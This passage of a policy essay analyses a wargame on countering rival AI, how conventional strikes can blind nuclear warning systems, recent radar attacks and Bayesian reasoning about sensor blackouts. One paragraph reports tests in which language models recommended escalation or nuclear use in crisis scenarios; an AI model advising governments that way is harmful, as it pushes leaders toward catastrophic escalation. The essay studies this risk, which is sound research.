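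The uninformed players hoped surveillance would show them how Purple used AI. They realised Purple might respond by deploying forces of its own, but thought the information was worth the risk. They also made more diplomatic approaches, because they believed both sides would be safer if each understood the other's AI.

These choices complicate the paper's advice to find out where rivals use AI. The better-informed players leaned towards targeting the decision and processing layers, whose loss is most likely to blind a rival and where the paper later proposes limits on attacks. The other players leaned towards targeting weapons. The difference was not statistically significant, so it may be chance. But an intelligence service that maps a rival's algorithms gives its own commanders a list of targets as well as things to avoid.

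### How much 29 players can show

An experiment that finds no significant difference may have found that the groups are alike, or it may have been too small to tell. Suppose that each group had 14 players and that about half of all players attacked a particular layer. Researchers usually want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference while accepting a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. The smallest difference between the groups that meets this standard is roughly

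(1.96 + 0.84) × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 14) ≈ 0.53

or a little over 50 percentage points. The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance of detection. The square root measures how much the gap between two groups of 14 would vary by luck.

With only 14 players in each group, even a striking result could count as "no significant difference". If four informed players and ten uninformed players had attacked weapons, Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, would have given a p-value of about 0.057, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. A true difference of 20 percentage points would have had less than a one-in-five chance of reaching significance. To detect it reliably, the organisers would have needed nearly 100 players in each group.

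The risk ratings have the same problem. The groups' averages would have had to differ by about one standard deviation to give a reliable result, which is a large effect in research on human judgement.

The published percentages suggest that the groups were slightly smaller still. In the informed group, 14 choices made up 36 per cent of the total, so the group made about 39 choices. In the uninformed group, 23 choices made up 60 per cent, so it made about 38. At three choices each, each group had 13 players, or 26 in all. Three players may not have submitted answers.

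Having three answers from each player helps a little in the first round. If all the answers were independent, the detectable difference would fall to about 32 points, but they weren't, because one person's three choices tend to reflect one overall strategy. The players also talked, so one persuasive person could have influenced a whole room.

The gap for mid-range signals, 36 against 60 per cent, is borderline statistically significant. A simple comparison of the counts gives a p-value between about 0.03 and 0.07, depending on the method and the exact totals. The evidence would be weaker after accounting for the repeated answers and for the fact that this is the most striking result among six levels of signal strength. It seems worth testing again with more people.

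The significant result from the third round calls for some caution too, because CSIS made at least six comparisons between the groups. If the intelligence estimate had no effect on anything, and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 per cent. Small experiments that find a significant effect also tend to exaggerate its size. Still, the direction of the effect makes sense, since the players explained that force would compensate for what they didn't know.

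The game offered 24 options to groups of about 14 people, and Reddie and colleagues point out that a game with more options needs a larger sample, other things being equal. They also observe that a scripted opponent produces consistent data but weakens the consequences of what players do. Green's diplomacy could not have prevented Purple's next attack, because that attack was already scripted.

### What the comparison leaves out

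Even a much larger version of this game would not have shown whether AI makes crises more dangerous, because both groups faced a rival that used AI and differed only in how much they knew about the rival's AI. CSIS nevertheless describes its result as evidence that different levels of AI capability had no observable effect on strategy, and as contrary to the view that AI is inherently escalatory. Testing that view would require a group facing a rival without AI. CSIS recommends adding such a group in future, along with players from more countries and a comparison with the general public.

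The risk scale had another weakness. The organisers asked how likely a response was to trigger nuclear escalation, but the six answers measured how bad the outcome might be, from no risk, through a limited conventional clash, to a large nuclear attack on civilians. A player who saw a 95 per cent chance of limited retaliation and a 5 per cent chance of nuclear war had no clear way to record both. The ratings could therefore easily have missed dead-hand escalation, which is improbable but catastrophic.

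In a larger game, AI also had limited importance in players' decisions. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, advise the US President during a confrontation with China near Taiwan. They randomly varied the accuracy of a new American AI weapon and how well its crew had trained. Neither affected the teams' choices. After the weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties, however, the teams' choices did depend on whether China was trying to escalate or to preserve the status quo.

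Their game concerned a state's own weapon, so it does not directly test how people react to a rival's algorithms. With 48 teams split evenly, it could also reliably detect only differences of about 40 percentage points or more. It does give reason to expect that the rival's behaviour will often matter more than technical details about AI. In the CSIS game, Purple behaved identically towards both groups, which may be partly why the groups responded alike.

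Language models can't yet make up for the shortage of human players. Lamparth and colleagues also ran their game with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. GPT-4 roughly matched the rate at which humans chose an action for only ten of the 21 possible actions, and GPT-4o for only nine. Telling the models to play pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. Newer models may imitate people better, but researchers would need to check them against human players first.

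Two of the researchers behind the game have since studied how AI models advise governments. In May 2026, CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* described tests in which the Chinese model Qwen2 chose the escalatory option almost 45 per cent of the time. In a follow-up study, DeepSeek, another Chinese model, recommended using nuclear weapons in more than 10 per cent of crisis scenarios. Such tests help to show what advice a leader might receive from software, but not what a human leader would do after losing that software or early warning.

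### How the dead hand entered the conclusions

The game measured which responses Green's advisers chose, which layer they wanted to attack and how dangerous they thought the result would be. It did not test how Purple would react to being blinded, because Purple was scripted and nobody on that side had to interpret a loss of information or decide whether to give a field commander launch authority. The danger of a dead-hand spiral is an inference from the fact that states will attack one another's battle networks and from knowledge of the Soviet system.

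The inference is sensible, but the experiment supports only its first step. Experienced people chose to attack the layers that contain a rival's algorithms, for understandable military reasons. Their reported reasons for restraint were civilian deaths and the bad advice that algorithms deprived of data might give. If they gave little thought to Purple's nuclear warning systems when choosing targets, an inadvertent attack on those systems is more plausible, because planners are unlikely to protect something they haven't considered.

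Earlier research used the same fictional rivals, Green and Purple, to study a similar problem. The Atlantic Council's *What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation?* (Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano, 2019) drew on a survey of 3,000 adults in the United States, Russia and Israel. The survey randomly varied whether a crisis between the rivals began with a cyber incident and whether respondents could choose a cyber response. The report concluded that cyber operations offer states a way out of escalation. *How Cyber Operations can Reduce Escalation Pressures* (Jensen, Valeriano and Whitt, 2024) later reported that participants in a wargame experiment who had no cyber options chose more escalatory conventional ones.

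Fischerkeller (2021), in *What Do We Know about Cyber Operations During Crises?*, called the 2019 policy claims "extrapolations rather than direct findings". Participants first said whether they wanted to calm the crisis, respond in kind or escalate, then picked from responses that the researchers had already labelled in those terms. Those who wanted calm tended to pick cyber operations labelled as calming, but nobody tested whether the target country would find them calming. The same objection applies to the AI game, where the organisers also graded the options themselves and the opponent could not react. A spoofing operation that Green's advisers see as slowing the crisis may look to Purple like the start of a decapitation strike.

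The third round put players partly in the position of a blinded state, since Purple had just attacked their satellites and warning radars. Both groups still kept their responses conventional. That is mildly reassuring, but players did not face the hardest part of being blinded, because their briefing told them what Purple had hit and that it had used conventional weapons. A real general staff might know only that the radars had gone silent. The game also had no comparison group whose radars had survived, so it can't show how much losing them affected decisions.

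A direct test would have players act as Purple and randomly vary which systems fail, without telling them why. Players could wait, delegate launch authority or automate it, and the test would record their choices. The International Crisis War Game, a larger exercise about cyberattacks on nuclear command, comes closer to this design than the game that produced the warning.

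## How conventional attacks reach nuclear warning and command systems

State A could blind State B while trying only to protect its ships. Strategists identified this danger decades before AI became a factor. Since 2024 there have been attacks on warning radars and nuclear bombers, and none of them led to nuclear use.

### From Soviet submarines to warning satellites

The classic account is Barry Posen's *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991), which an Atlantic Council brief (2021) still counts among the most important books on the subject. It examines how NATO planned to fight the Soviet Union without nuclear weapons. NATO's aircraft would have had to knock out air-defence radars and command posts, some of which the Soviets also needed to detect incoming nuclear bombers. In northern seas, American submarines would have hunted Soviet ones, and a crew that hears a submarine can't always tell whether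 it carries torpedoes or nuclear missiles.

Posen blamed a combination of factors. Military organisations prefer offensive operations because these seem to remove a threat at its source. The fog of war keeps leaders from knowing what their own forces have hit and how the enemy interprets it. Politicians seldom know the war plans well enough to notice which targets matter to the enemy's deterrent. Even without believing that a nuclear attack had begun, the victim could see its second-strike capability shrinking and wonder how much would be left in a week.

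Some of this pressure on the Soviet nuclear deterrent was deliberate, even if the US did not intend to provoke a nuclear response. In 1986 the head of the US Navy publicly described attacks on Soviet missile submarines as a way to push Moscow towards ending a war.

In Posen's Europe the danger came mostly from nuclear forces close to the fighting. Acton (2018), in *Escalation Through Entanglement*, extended the argument to equipment in orbit or far from any battlefield, which conventional weapons can increasingly reach. Acton describes three routes from such an attack to nuclear escalation:

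- **Crisis instability.** The victim fears that it is about to lose its nuclear forces and feels pressure to use them first. This fits states with small or vulnerable arsenals best.
- **Misinterpreted warning.** The victim takes an attack on its sensors as preparation for a nuclear strike, although the attacker wanted only a conventional advantage.
- **The damage-limitation window.** The victim needs its sensors to find enemy launchers and to guide missile defences. If it expects a nuclear war and is losing those sensors, it has a reason to strike the enemy's nuclear forces while it still can.

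A misinterpreted warning could lead even a state confident of surviving a first strike to escalate. In *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, Acton (2020) gives the example of an American government that wrongly concludes, during a war with Russia, that hackers are attacking its early-warning system. Because American missile defences use early-warning data, officials might conclude that Moscow was weakening those defences before launching nuclear missiles.

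The damage-limitation window matters only to a state that plans to reduce the harm it would suffer in a nuclear war by destroying the other side's weapons. The United States openly has such plans, and Acton notes that experts attribute similar ones to Russia. But American policy may be changing. Liang (2026), in *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push*, cites an August 2026 NBC News report that a Pentagon review would give damage limitation less weight. If that happens, Washington would have less reason to hurry after losing a satellite, though it could still misread the attack.

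Hacking creates further risks. Acton points out that a victim may mistake spying for sabotage, because it takes time to work out what malware does, and the vulnerability that let a spy in would also let an attacker in. Malware meant for a conventional system may spread to a nuclear one. The victim may also blame its opponent for a third country's operation. All three risks apply to countering algorithms, since an attacker who wants to corrupt B's targeting software usually has to break into B's networks and explore them first.

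### One satellite with two jobs

The United States keeps infrared satellites in high orbits to detect the heat of missile launches. Suppose State A has a similar satellite above the disputed island, and this time B does the blinding.

B fires a ballistic missile at an aircraft carrier 1,500 kilometres away, a flight of about ten minutes. Within roughly the first minute, the satellite detects the exhaust, software estimates where the missile is heading, and the carrier's escorts learn where to point their radars. Even in a purely conventional war, B's commanders have a strong reason to dazzle the satellite with a laser or jam its data link, because either could make the missile more likely to hit.

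But the same satellite watches B's intercontinental missiles. A missile on an efficient 10,000-kilometre path flies for about 32 minutes, and for much of that time the curve of the Earth hides it from radars near the target. A radar on the ground can see the missile only when

r × cos α > R

where r is the missile's distance from the centre of the Earth, R is the Earth's radius (6,371 kilometres) and α is the angle, measured at the Earth's centre, between the missile and the radar. For a radar beside the target, this first holds when the missile is about 3,600 kilometres away and 1,200 kilometres up.

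| First sensor to detect the missile | Approximate time left before impact |
|---|---|
| Satellite | 31 minutes |
| Radar 1,500 km in front of the target | 17 minutes |
| Radar beside the target | 11 minutes |

Without the satellite, A's leaders lose between 14 and 20 minutes and a way to check the radar's reports. When a satellite and a radar both report an attack, a fault in one of them is unlikely to be the explanation, but a radar alone has nothing to confirm or contradict it. TWZ's *Iranian Attacks On Prized Missile Defense Radars Are A Wake-Up Call* makes the same point about losing radars, which leaves fewer ways to check that a track is real.

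If A has several satellites over the region, B has little reason to attack just one, because the others would still warn the carrier. B gains a conventional advantage only by blinding enough of them to leave a gap in coverage, which also leaves a gap in A's nuclear warning.

### Would China misread an American campaign?

*Would China Go Nuclear?* (Talmadge, 2017) applies this reasoning to a war between the United States and China. To defend Taiwan, American forces might attack Chinese missiles, submarines, air defences and command systems. China could then reasonably suspect that the United States was using conventional weapons to destroy China's nuclear forces, or was preparing to destroy them with nuclear weapons. Talmadge thinks China might respond with limited nuclear use, to gain a military advantage or to coerce the United States into stopping, even though China has pledged never to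 use nuclear weapons first.

Talmadge's later essay for *Foreign Affairs*, republished as Al Majalla's *Beijing's Nuclear Option*, traces the problem to how China mixes its nuclear and conventional forces. She calls the risk "not high in absolute terms" but dangerous because of what would follow. Dennis Blair, a retired admiral and former commander of American forces in the Pacific, had put the odds of a nuclear exchange "somewhere between nil and zero". In a reply, Arcanum's *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2018), he objected that Talmadge assumes an immediate, full-scale assault on Chinese military targets and neglects how high the nuclear threshold would be.

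Much of this disagreement is about how the United States would fight. A campaign that stayed at sea, or grew in stages, would give China's leaders more time and more evidence of American aims. But American strategists have published plans that look much more like the war Talmadge describes.

China's forces have changed since 2017 as well. The Pentagon estimated that China had a little over 600 warheads in 2024, more than double the usual estimates from the time of her article. A larger arsenal is harder to destroy, which should reduce China's fear of losing it. But the Pentagon also reports that China is building warning satellites and preparing to launch on warning. A state that plans to rely on warning has more to lose when someone interferes with its warning systems. Misinterpreted warning may therefore be a growing danger, even as crisis instability becomes less of one.

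### Plans to blind

In 2010 the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank, published *AirSea Battle*, by Jan van Tol and colleagues. They proposed that American and allied forces first withstand a Chinese attack and then carry out a "blinding campaign" against the Chinese military's battle networks. Its targets included ocean-surveillance satellites and long-range radars. American and allied forces would also strike Chinese missile forces. Van Tol and his colleagues assumed that mutual nuclear deterrence would hold throughout.

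Critics disputed that assumption. In *Offshore Control* (2012), T. X. Hammes, a retired Marine colonel, proposed a distant naval blockade instead, partly because it would avoid strikes on the Chinese mainland and so lower the nuclear risk. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni complained in 2013 that the Pentagon was preparing for such a war without a proper decision by elected leaders. The Pentagon answered that its own version of AirSea Battle was a way of operating against modern defences, not a war plan for China. It dropped the name in 2015.

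The US Navy still aims to defeat the command, computing, surveillance and targeting systems that let an enemy find its ships, and now calls this "counter-C5ISRT". The Space Force has acquired ground-based jammers, such as Meadowlands, that can interrupt satellite communications. Many of the satellites used to find ships play no part in missile warning, but the links and processing centres that support them may be less separate from the warning system.

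Chinese strategists plan along similar lines. Jeffrey Engstrom's *Systems Confrontation and System Destruction Warfare* (2018), a RAND study of Chinese military writing, describes a theory of victory in which one side paralyses the other's "operational system" instead of destroying its forces one by one. The writers he studied recommend attacking information flows, essential functions such as command and reconnaissance, the nodes that hold the network together, and the timing of the cycle from detection to attack. According to the Pentagon, China's military also wants to use big data and AI to find weak points in the American system quickly. The American and Chinese militaries therefore both expect to attack the other's information systems early, when each knows least about what the other intends.

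AI makes the processing hub a more tempting target. Before machines could merge satellite, radar and radio data, an attacker had to defeat several headquarters and many analysts to slow an enemy's targeting. If one centre now does that work for B's whole fleet, A can protect its ships by disabling a single site. If that site also handles nuclear warning, it is the kind of large shared hub that most worries Schneider as a cause of inadvertent nuclear use.

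Software also makes it harder for A to avoid hitting nuclear warning systems by mistake. A warning radar has a recognisable shape and points in a known direction, but a data centre looks much the same whether it sorts pictures of ships or missile alerts. B can move a warning program to another building overnight, leaving A's target list out of date. B may also use one model to recognise both anti-ship and intercontinental missiles, so false data that A plants to confuse the first task could affect the second.

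Moving work between sites can also help B. A sensible defender would keep copies of the warning software in several places so that it would survive the loss of any one hub.

### What nuclear powers threaten to do

Governments have tried to protect their warning and command systems by threatening nuclear retaliation. The U.S. Department of Defense's *2018 Nuclear Posture Review* reserved nuclear use for "extreme circumstances" but expanded what these might include. According to NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, the new text covered non-nuclear attacks on nuclear forces, "their command and control, or warning and attack assessment capabilities". The 2010 review had no such list.

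The Biden administration used looser language in its 2022 review, which referred to "a narrow range of other high consequence, strategic-level attacks" (quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, 2022). In a fact sheet, the U.S. Department of Defense (2022) promised a "very high bar" for nuclear use and argued that some ambiguity would complicate an adversary's decisions.

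These documents may have no successor. *U.S. Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2026) reported that Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators in March 2026 that he did not plan a formal posture review and praised the 2018 declaratory policy. A less formal review of nuclear strategy is under way, but Liang reports that Colby and the head of Strategic Command confirmed in August that declaratory policy would not change. An adversary should probably assume that the explicit reference to warning systems still reflects American thinking.

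Russia's 2020 nuclear deterrence policy listed four conditions that could lead to nuclear use. One was an enemy attack on critical state or military sites whose loss would disrupt a nuclear response, which could include warning radars and command posts. A revised version, which President Vladimir Putin approved in November 2024, kept this condition and added others, including reliable information about a mass launch of aircraft, cruise missiles or drones that cross Russia's border. It also treats aggression by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear power's support as a joint attack by both.

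North Korea went furthest with its law of September 2022, which requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", under a plan decided in advance, if an attack endangers the command system of its nuclear forces. The law also permits nuclear use if the leadership judges that an attack on itself, even a non-nuclear one, is imminent. Outsiders don't know what technical or human arrangements, if any, would make the strike automatic.

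The American and Russian wording, unlike the North Korean, leaves leaders free to do nothing. None of the three governments makes the attacker's intention a condition, so a strike that damaged nuclear warning by mistake could qualify. The threats may deter an enemy from deliberately attacking a warning radar, but they can't deter A from hitting a data centre if A doesn't know that warning depends on it.

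### Attacks on Russian radars and bombers

Around 23 May 2024, Ukrainian drones damaged an early-warning radar at Armavir in southern Russia. TWZ published satellite images showing debris around the southwest-facing array. A few days later, Ukraine attacked another warning radar near Orsk, roughly 1,500 kilometres away. An American official told the *Washington Post* that these sites had not been involved in Russia's war and that Washington had raised its concerns with Kyiv. A Ukrainian official replied that Russia used them to watch Ukrainian drones and missiles. The two governments, although partners, disagreed about whether the radars served Russia's conventional war as well as nuclear warning.

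After the radar attacks, Russia continued the war with conventional weapons. It revised its nuclear doctrine six months later but presented the change mainly as a response to Western help with long-range strikes, so the radar attacks may have had little influence on it.

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine launched drones from trucks parked near several Russian air bases. Its security service said it had hit 41 strategic aircraft, while American officials put the number at about 20. These bombers can carry nuclear weapons, but they had also been firing conventional missiles at Ukrainian cities, which gave Ukraine a strong reason to destroy them. Putin told President Trump that Russia would have to respond, and on 6 June Russia hit Kyiv and other cities with a large missile and drone attack. The response stayed conventional, and Russia still had its land-based missiles, submarines and most of its bombers.

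A smaller case from November 2026 shows how a state can create entanglement during a war. Militarnyi's *Russians Turned MRIK-VKO Radar Station Toward Ukraine Before DIU Strike* (2026) reported that Russian troops had turned a radar in the Smolensk region towards Ukraine to detect ballistic missiles. This gave Ukraine a better reason to attack the site. Ukraine's military intelligence service later said that it had struck the site, which monitored air and space and supplied data to Russian air and missile defences (Militarnyi, *Defense Intelligence of Ukraine Confirms Strike on Russian Aerospace Surveillance Facility*, 2026). It is unclear whether the radar had any role in nuclear warning.

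### Iran's attacks on radars and data centres

Iran attacked American sensors from the first day of the war that began on 28 February 2026. It damaged a large American-built early-warning radar in Qatar, whose three faces together cover every direction. At least one face was hit, though Militarnyi's *Iran Damages U.S. Strategic AN/FPS-132 Radar in Qatar* noted that the other two might still work. Ground photographs show burnt components but don't establish whether the radar can be repaired (The Aviationist, 2026). Iran also appears to have destroyed a mobile missile-defence radar in Jordan. According to TWZ, only 16 of that type had been built for all customers.

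Iran had ordinary military reasons to target these radars, which guide the interceptors that shoot down its missiles and can't move out of the way of an attack. *Iranian strikes target the infrastructure behind US airpower* (Scanlon, 2026) quotes an analyst who thought Iran had deliberately targeted radars and communications, refuelling aircraft and finally an airborne command aircraft. In *Iran targeted US air defenses then hit aircraft and buildings* (ABC News, 2026), the Associated Press counted more than 115 damaging strikes on 26 sites through August. Iran concentrated first on aircraft hangars and the systems that detect incoming attacks, which made it easier to strike other buildings.

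The United States hurried to replace the radar in Jordan and, according to regional officials, moved many aircraft, air defences and communications systems out of the Gulf. It kept fighting with conventional weapons.

On 1 March Iranian drones also hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that Iran confirmed it had targeted Amazon's cloud, and describes the strikes as the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size. Kahn (2026) lists banking and payments among the services that failed. The American military runs some of its AI on Amazon's cloud but has not disclosed whether the strikes affected its operations. There is no public evidence that nuclear warning data passed through these facilities.

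### Why the strikes did not lead to nuclear use

Neither Ukraine nor Iran has nuclear weapons. When the Armavir radar was damaged, Russian officers did not have to consider whether a Ukrainian nuclear strike would follow. They might have worried that the United States would exploit the gap, but American officials were openly unhappy about the attack, and Russia had other radars and satellites that could detect missiles. The Pentagon was even safer in the Gulf, which is far from the radars that guard North America.

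The victims also knew what had happened. Drones leave wreckage, the attackers often announced their success, and commercial satellite pictures showed the damage within days. Leaders in Moscow and Washington remained in contact with their forces and had plenty of conventional ways to hit back. Using nuclear weapons against a much weaker enemy would have done them enormous political damage for little military gain.

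The strikes are fairly good evidence that crossing the American or Russian threshold does not automatically trigger a nuclear response, at least when the damage is limited and the attacker can't follow up with a nuclear strike. Iran's campaign also supports Acton's premise that a conventional attacker has good reason to hit warning sensors early.

These attacks are a poor test of how a state would react to being blinded. No victim lost its overall view of possible nuclear attacks, and none had to guess why a system had gone silent. There are also few cases. If the attacks on Armavir, Orsk, the bomber bases, the Gulf radars and Smolensk were independent and each carried a 45 per cent chance of nuclear use, all five would still pass without it about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). The true risk was surely far lower, but the evidence for that is the circumstances of these wars rather than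 the number of cases.

Military planners may find it reassuring that Russia lost a warning radar and a squadron's worth of bombers without using nuclear weapons. An officer could cite that record in proposing to blind Chinese sensors in the first hours of a war over Taiwan. But Russia suffered those losses at the hands of Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, while China's leaders would be facing an opponent with thousands of nuclear warheads.

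## What a state infers when its warning systems go dark

Russia knew who had hit its Armavir radar, but State B's duty officers may have much less to go on. If their screens go blank during the fighting over the island, the cause could be a broken cable, an attack meant to protect A's ships, or the first minutes of a nuclear war. The more often screens go blank for other reasons, the weaker a blank screen is as evidence of nuclear war.

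### How much a blank screen tells

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, is easiest to use with odds:

odds of attack after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if there is an attack ÷ chance of the evidence if there is none)

Statisticians call the fraction in brackets the likelihood ratio. The numbers that follow are illustrative. Suppose that in a severe crisis B's leaders put the chance that a nuclear attack is under way at 5 per cent, or odds of 1 to 19.

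If the sensors work and show an empty sky, and that result is 20 times more likely without an attack than with one, the odds of an attack fall from 1/19 (a probability of 5 per cent) to 1/19 × 1/20 = 1/380 (about 0.3 per cent).

B's leaders think there is a 95 per cent chance that their sensors would be dark in a nuclear attack, because an attacker would almost certainly blind them first. But A has been jamming and hacking for days, so the sensors are dark half the time even without a nuclear attack. If the sensors are dark, the odds of a nuclear attack therefore rise from 1/19 to 1/19 × 95/50 = 1/10, a probability of about 9 per cent.

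If the chance of a blackout without an attack is only 2 per cent, the same blackout puts the odds of an attack at 1/19 × 95/2 = 2.5, a probability of about 71 per cent.

| Chance of attack before checking the sensors | Sensors work and show nothing | Sensors dark, blackouts common | Sensors dark, blackouts rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.005% | 0.2% | 4.5% |
| 5% | 0.3% | 9% | 71% |
| 20% | 1% | 32% | 92% |

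When blackouts are common, losing its sensors raises B's estimate of the probability of attack only from 5 to 9 per cent. If the sensors had been working and had shown no attack, the estimate would have fallen to 0.3 per cent. The odds of attack are 38 times higher in a blackout than when working sensors show nothing. A factor of 20 comes from losing the reassurance of a clear reading, and only a factor of 1.9 comes from the blackout itself as evidence of attack. A can therefore make B much more afraid without doing anything that looks particularly like a first strike.

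What a state infers from a lost signal also depends on whether it is already in a crisis. In October 2010 a launch centre in Wyoming lost contact with 50 nuclear missiles for nearly an hour because of a badly installed circuit card. According to *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*, a fact sheet from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, people argued afterwards about readiness and safeguards against unauthorised launch. The United States was not in a crisis with another nuclear power, so there was little reason to suspect an attack.

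B's beliefs about A's plans also affect the calculation. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* (Lindsay, 2019) describes Canopy Wing, an American Cold War programme to degrade Soviet control of nuclear and conventional forces. Warsaw Pact officials learned of it through espionage and said that it "sent ice-cold shivers down our spines". A state that has read such a plan will expect its warning systems to go dark before an attack.

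A could try to calm B by explaining that it had disabled only the software that finds ships. But Lindsay points out that hackers usually have to keep their access secret, because a victim who learns of it can block it. An explanation detailed enough to be credible might show B how to shut A out of the network, and B might still not believe it.

The risk of alerting the target by blinding its warning systems can also discourage a surprise attack. *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning*, a declassified study for the Pentagon by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, observes that an enemy could spoof, black out or attack the American missile-warning radars of the 1960s. However, the United States could treat any of these as a sign of attack, so an enemy who blinded the radars might lose the advantage of surprise. In a war with daily blackouts, each one causes less alarm,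 but this protection weakens because a blackout that accompanies a real first strike is harder to recognize.

### When launching would seem worthwhile

An estimate of 9 or 71 per cent doesn't tell B's leaders what to do. That depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that the attack is real, C the cost of launching in error, and L the loss from waiting if the attack is real. Launching has an expected cost of (1 − p)C, and waiting has an expected cost of pL. Launching costs less on average when p is above

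p* = C/(C + L)

If C is 19 times L, the threshold is 95 per cent, and B should wait even when a rare blackout raises its estimate to 71 per cent. The same blackout would justify a launch if C equals L, because the threshold is then 50 per cent. An estimate of 9 per cent would justify a launch only if waiting were at least ten times as bad as starting a nuclear war by mistake.

L covers only what an early launch could save, chiefly B's own weapons and whatever damage B could prevent by destroying missiles that A has held back. It is easy to overestimate L by counting all the destruction an attack would cause, including damage from missiles already in flight, which will arrive whatever B does. C includes a nuclear war that might otherwise never have happened. For most states C should therefore be much larger than L, although a frightened leader may not see it that way.

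Survivable forces raise the threshold by making L smaller. If all of B's missiles are in fixed silos and L is a third of C, the threshold is 75 per cent. Missiles on submarines can still retaliate the next day, so if B deploys enough of them to reduce L to a ninety-ninth of C, the threshold rises to 99 per cent. American planners reasoned this way in the early 1960s. Wainstein and colleagues report that the planners expected Polaris submarine missiles and Minuteman silo missiles to ride out an attack, so these weapons depended less on warning. Bombers depended on it more because they had to take off to survive.

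Unlike missiles, bombers can be recalled, so sending them up by mistake does far less harm than a mistaken launch and is justified at a much lower probability of attack. If an unnecessary take-off does a twentieth of the harm that a necessary one would prevent, the order is worth giving when the chance of an attack is about 5 per cent. The same goes for raising the alert level or passing authority to lower commanders, at least if leaders count only the immediate harm. A blackout may therefore justify these steps even if it falls well short of justifying a missile launch.

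The formula leaves out much of what makes such a decision hard. It assumes a state must launch now or never, although waiting brings new evidence. On 28 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile that would hit near Tampa, Florida, at 9:02 a.m. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) then learned that nothing had exploded. The operators had been running a test tape when a real satellite came over the horizon and confused them. Other radars that could have checked the report were not operating.

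The formula also assumes that leaders have a definite probability of an attack and can measure both losses on one scale. In practice they would have a few minutes and a rough sense of danger. The formula treats the probability as fixed while they decide, although B's preparations could alarm A and make an attack more likely.

### Four minutes in November 1961

On 24 November 1961, during a US-Soviet crisis over Berlin, the US Strategic Air Command (SAC) lost contact with its warning system. SAC controlled the country's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. The *Washington Star* article *4-Minute Nightmare* (Fryklund, 1962) revealed the incident about four months later.

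At 5 a.m., lights on a signal board at Strategic Air Command's headquarters in Omaha showed that something was wrong with the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, the large radars that watched for missiles over the Arctic. The officers knew that a Soviet attack might well begin by destroying these radars, and that missiles could land within 15 minutes of crossing the Arctic. They tried to call the air defence headquarters in Colorado Springs, but those lines were dead as well.

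They could think of two explanations, a Soviet attack or a simultaneous failure of the circuits, and according to Fryklund "both seemed unlikely". Intelligence had reported no Soviet preparations, and the Soviet Union had only enough missiles and bombers to wound the United States and bring about its own destruction. But SAC had duplicate circuits that were supposed to make a simultaneous failure impossible. General Thomas Power, SAC's commander, ordered all the bombers on alert to taxi to their runways and prepare to take off.

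Contact returned after just over four minutes. The backup lines had all run through one point, where the fault occurred. The Union of Concerned Scientists traces the fault to a single AT&T switch in Colorado. The telephone company had assured the government that the circuits were redundant, but they weren't.

This hidden connection made the evidence look much stronger than it was. The earlier illustrative figures were a 5 per cent prior chance of attack and a 2 per cent chance that a link fails for an innocent reason. If two links fail independently, the chance of losing both for innocent reasons is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04 per cent, and an officer who loses both would put the probability of attack at about 99 per cent. If both run through one switch, losing the second link adds no evidence, because the chance of losing both innocently is still 2 per cent, and the probability of attack is 71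 per cent.

Power's response fits the threshold argument fairly well. He took a reversible step that would protect the bombers if the attack was real. Even if they had taken off, they would have turned back unless they received a further order. Fryklund wrote that military and civilian leaders would have had at least two hours to check the alarm. A commander with only fixed missiles would have had no comparable middle course.

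Accounts of the incident differ in some details. Fryklund says the restored lines ended the alarm, whereas the Union of Concerned Scientists says a bomber circling over the radar at Thule, Greenland, made contact with the site. Both may have happened within the same few minutes. The Canadian Pugwash Group's *20 Mishaps That Might Have Started a Nuclear War* says SAC lost contact with three radar sites, but only two were in service. A NORAD history of late 1962 still listed the third as due to start operating in 1963.

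### Telling a fault from an attack

According to Kristensen's *The Airborne Alert Program Over Greenland*, SAC kept a nuclear-armed bomber circling above Thule, on a mission called Hard Head, so that its crew could see whether the base and the radar were still there. The crew could report to SAC without using the telephone lines from the radar.

This safeguard carried its own danger. On 21 January 1968 a fire broke out aboard the aircraft on duty, and it crashed on the sea ice near the base with four nuclear bombs. If it had hit the radar, SAC would have lost both the warning site and the aircraft watching it at once, much as it lost two supposedly independent lines in 1961. The next day SAC ordered the nuclear weapons off its airborne alert flights.

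The Air Force also built a system to detect nuclear explosions on the ground. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Atomic Bomb Alarm* says it covered about 100 military sites and cities, as well as the warning radars, and was meant to help leaders avoid launching missiles by mistake. Computers Are Bad's newsletter article *Bomb Alarm System* (2022) describes its engineering.

Three sensors surrounded each site, 11 miles from its centre. They responded to the double flash of a nuclear explosion, a very short pulse of light followed by a longer one. The light would arrive almost instantly and the blast wave most of a minute later, so a sensor had time to report the explosion before being destroyed. In normal conditions, each sensor sent a steady tone down its line, and the display showed green. An explosion changed the tone and turned the display red. If the tone stopped, the display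 turned yellow.

Silence was a separate signal from an explosion. The three sensors around a site reported through different control centres, so losing one centre did not silence them all. If a telegraph line broke, the stations beyond the break began reporting unprompted after two and a half minutes, which showed engineers where the damage was.

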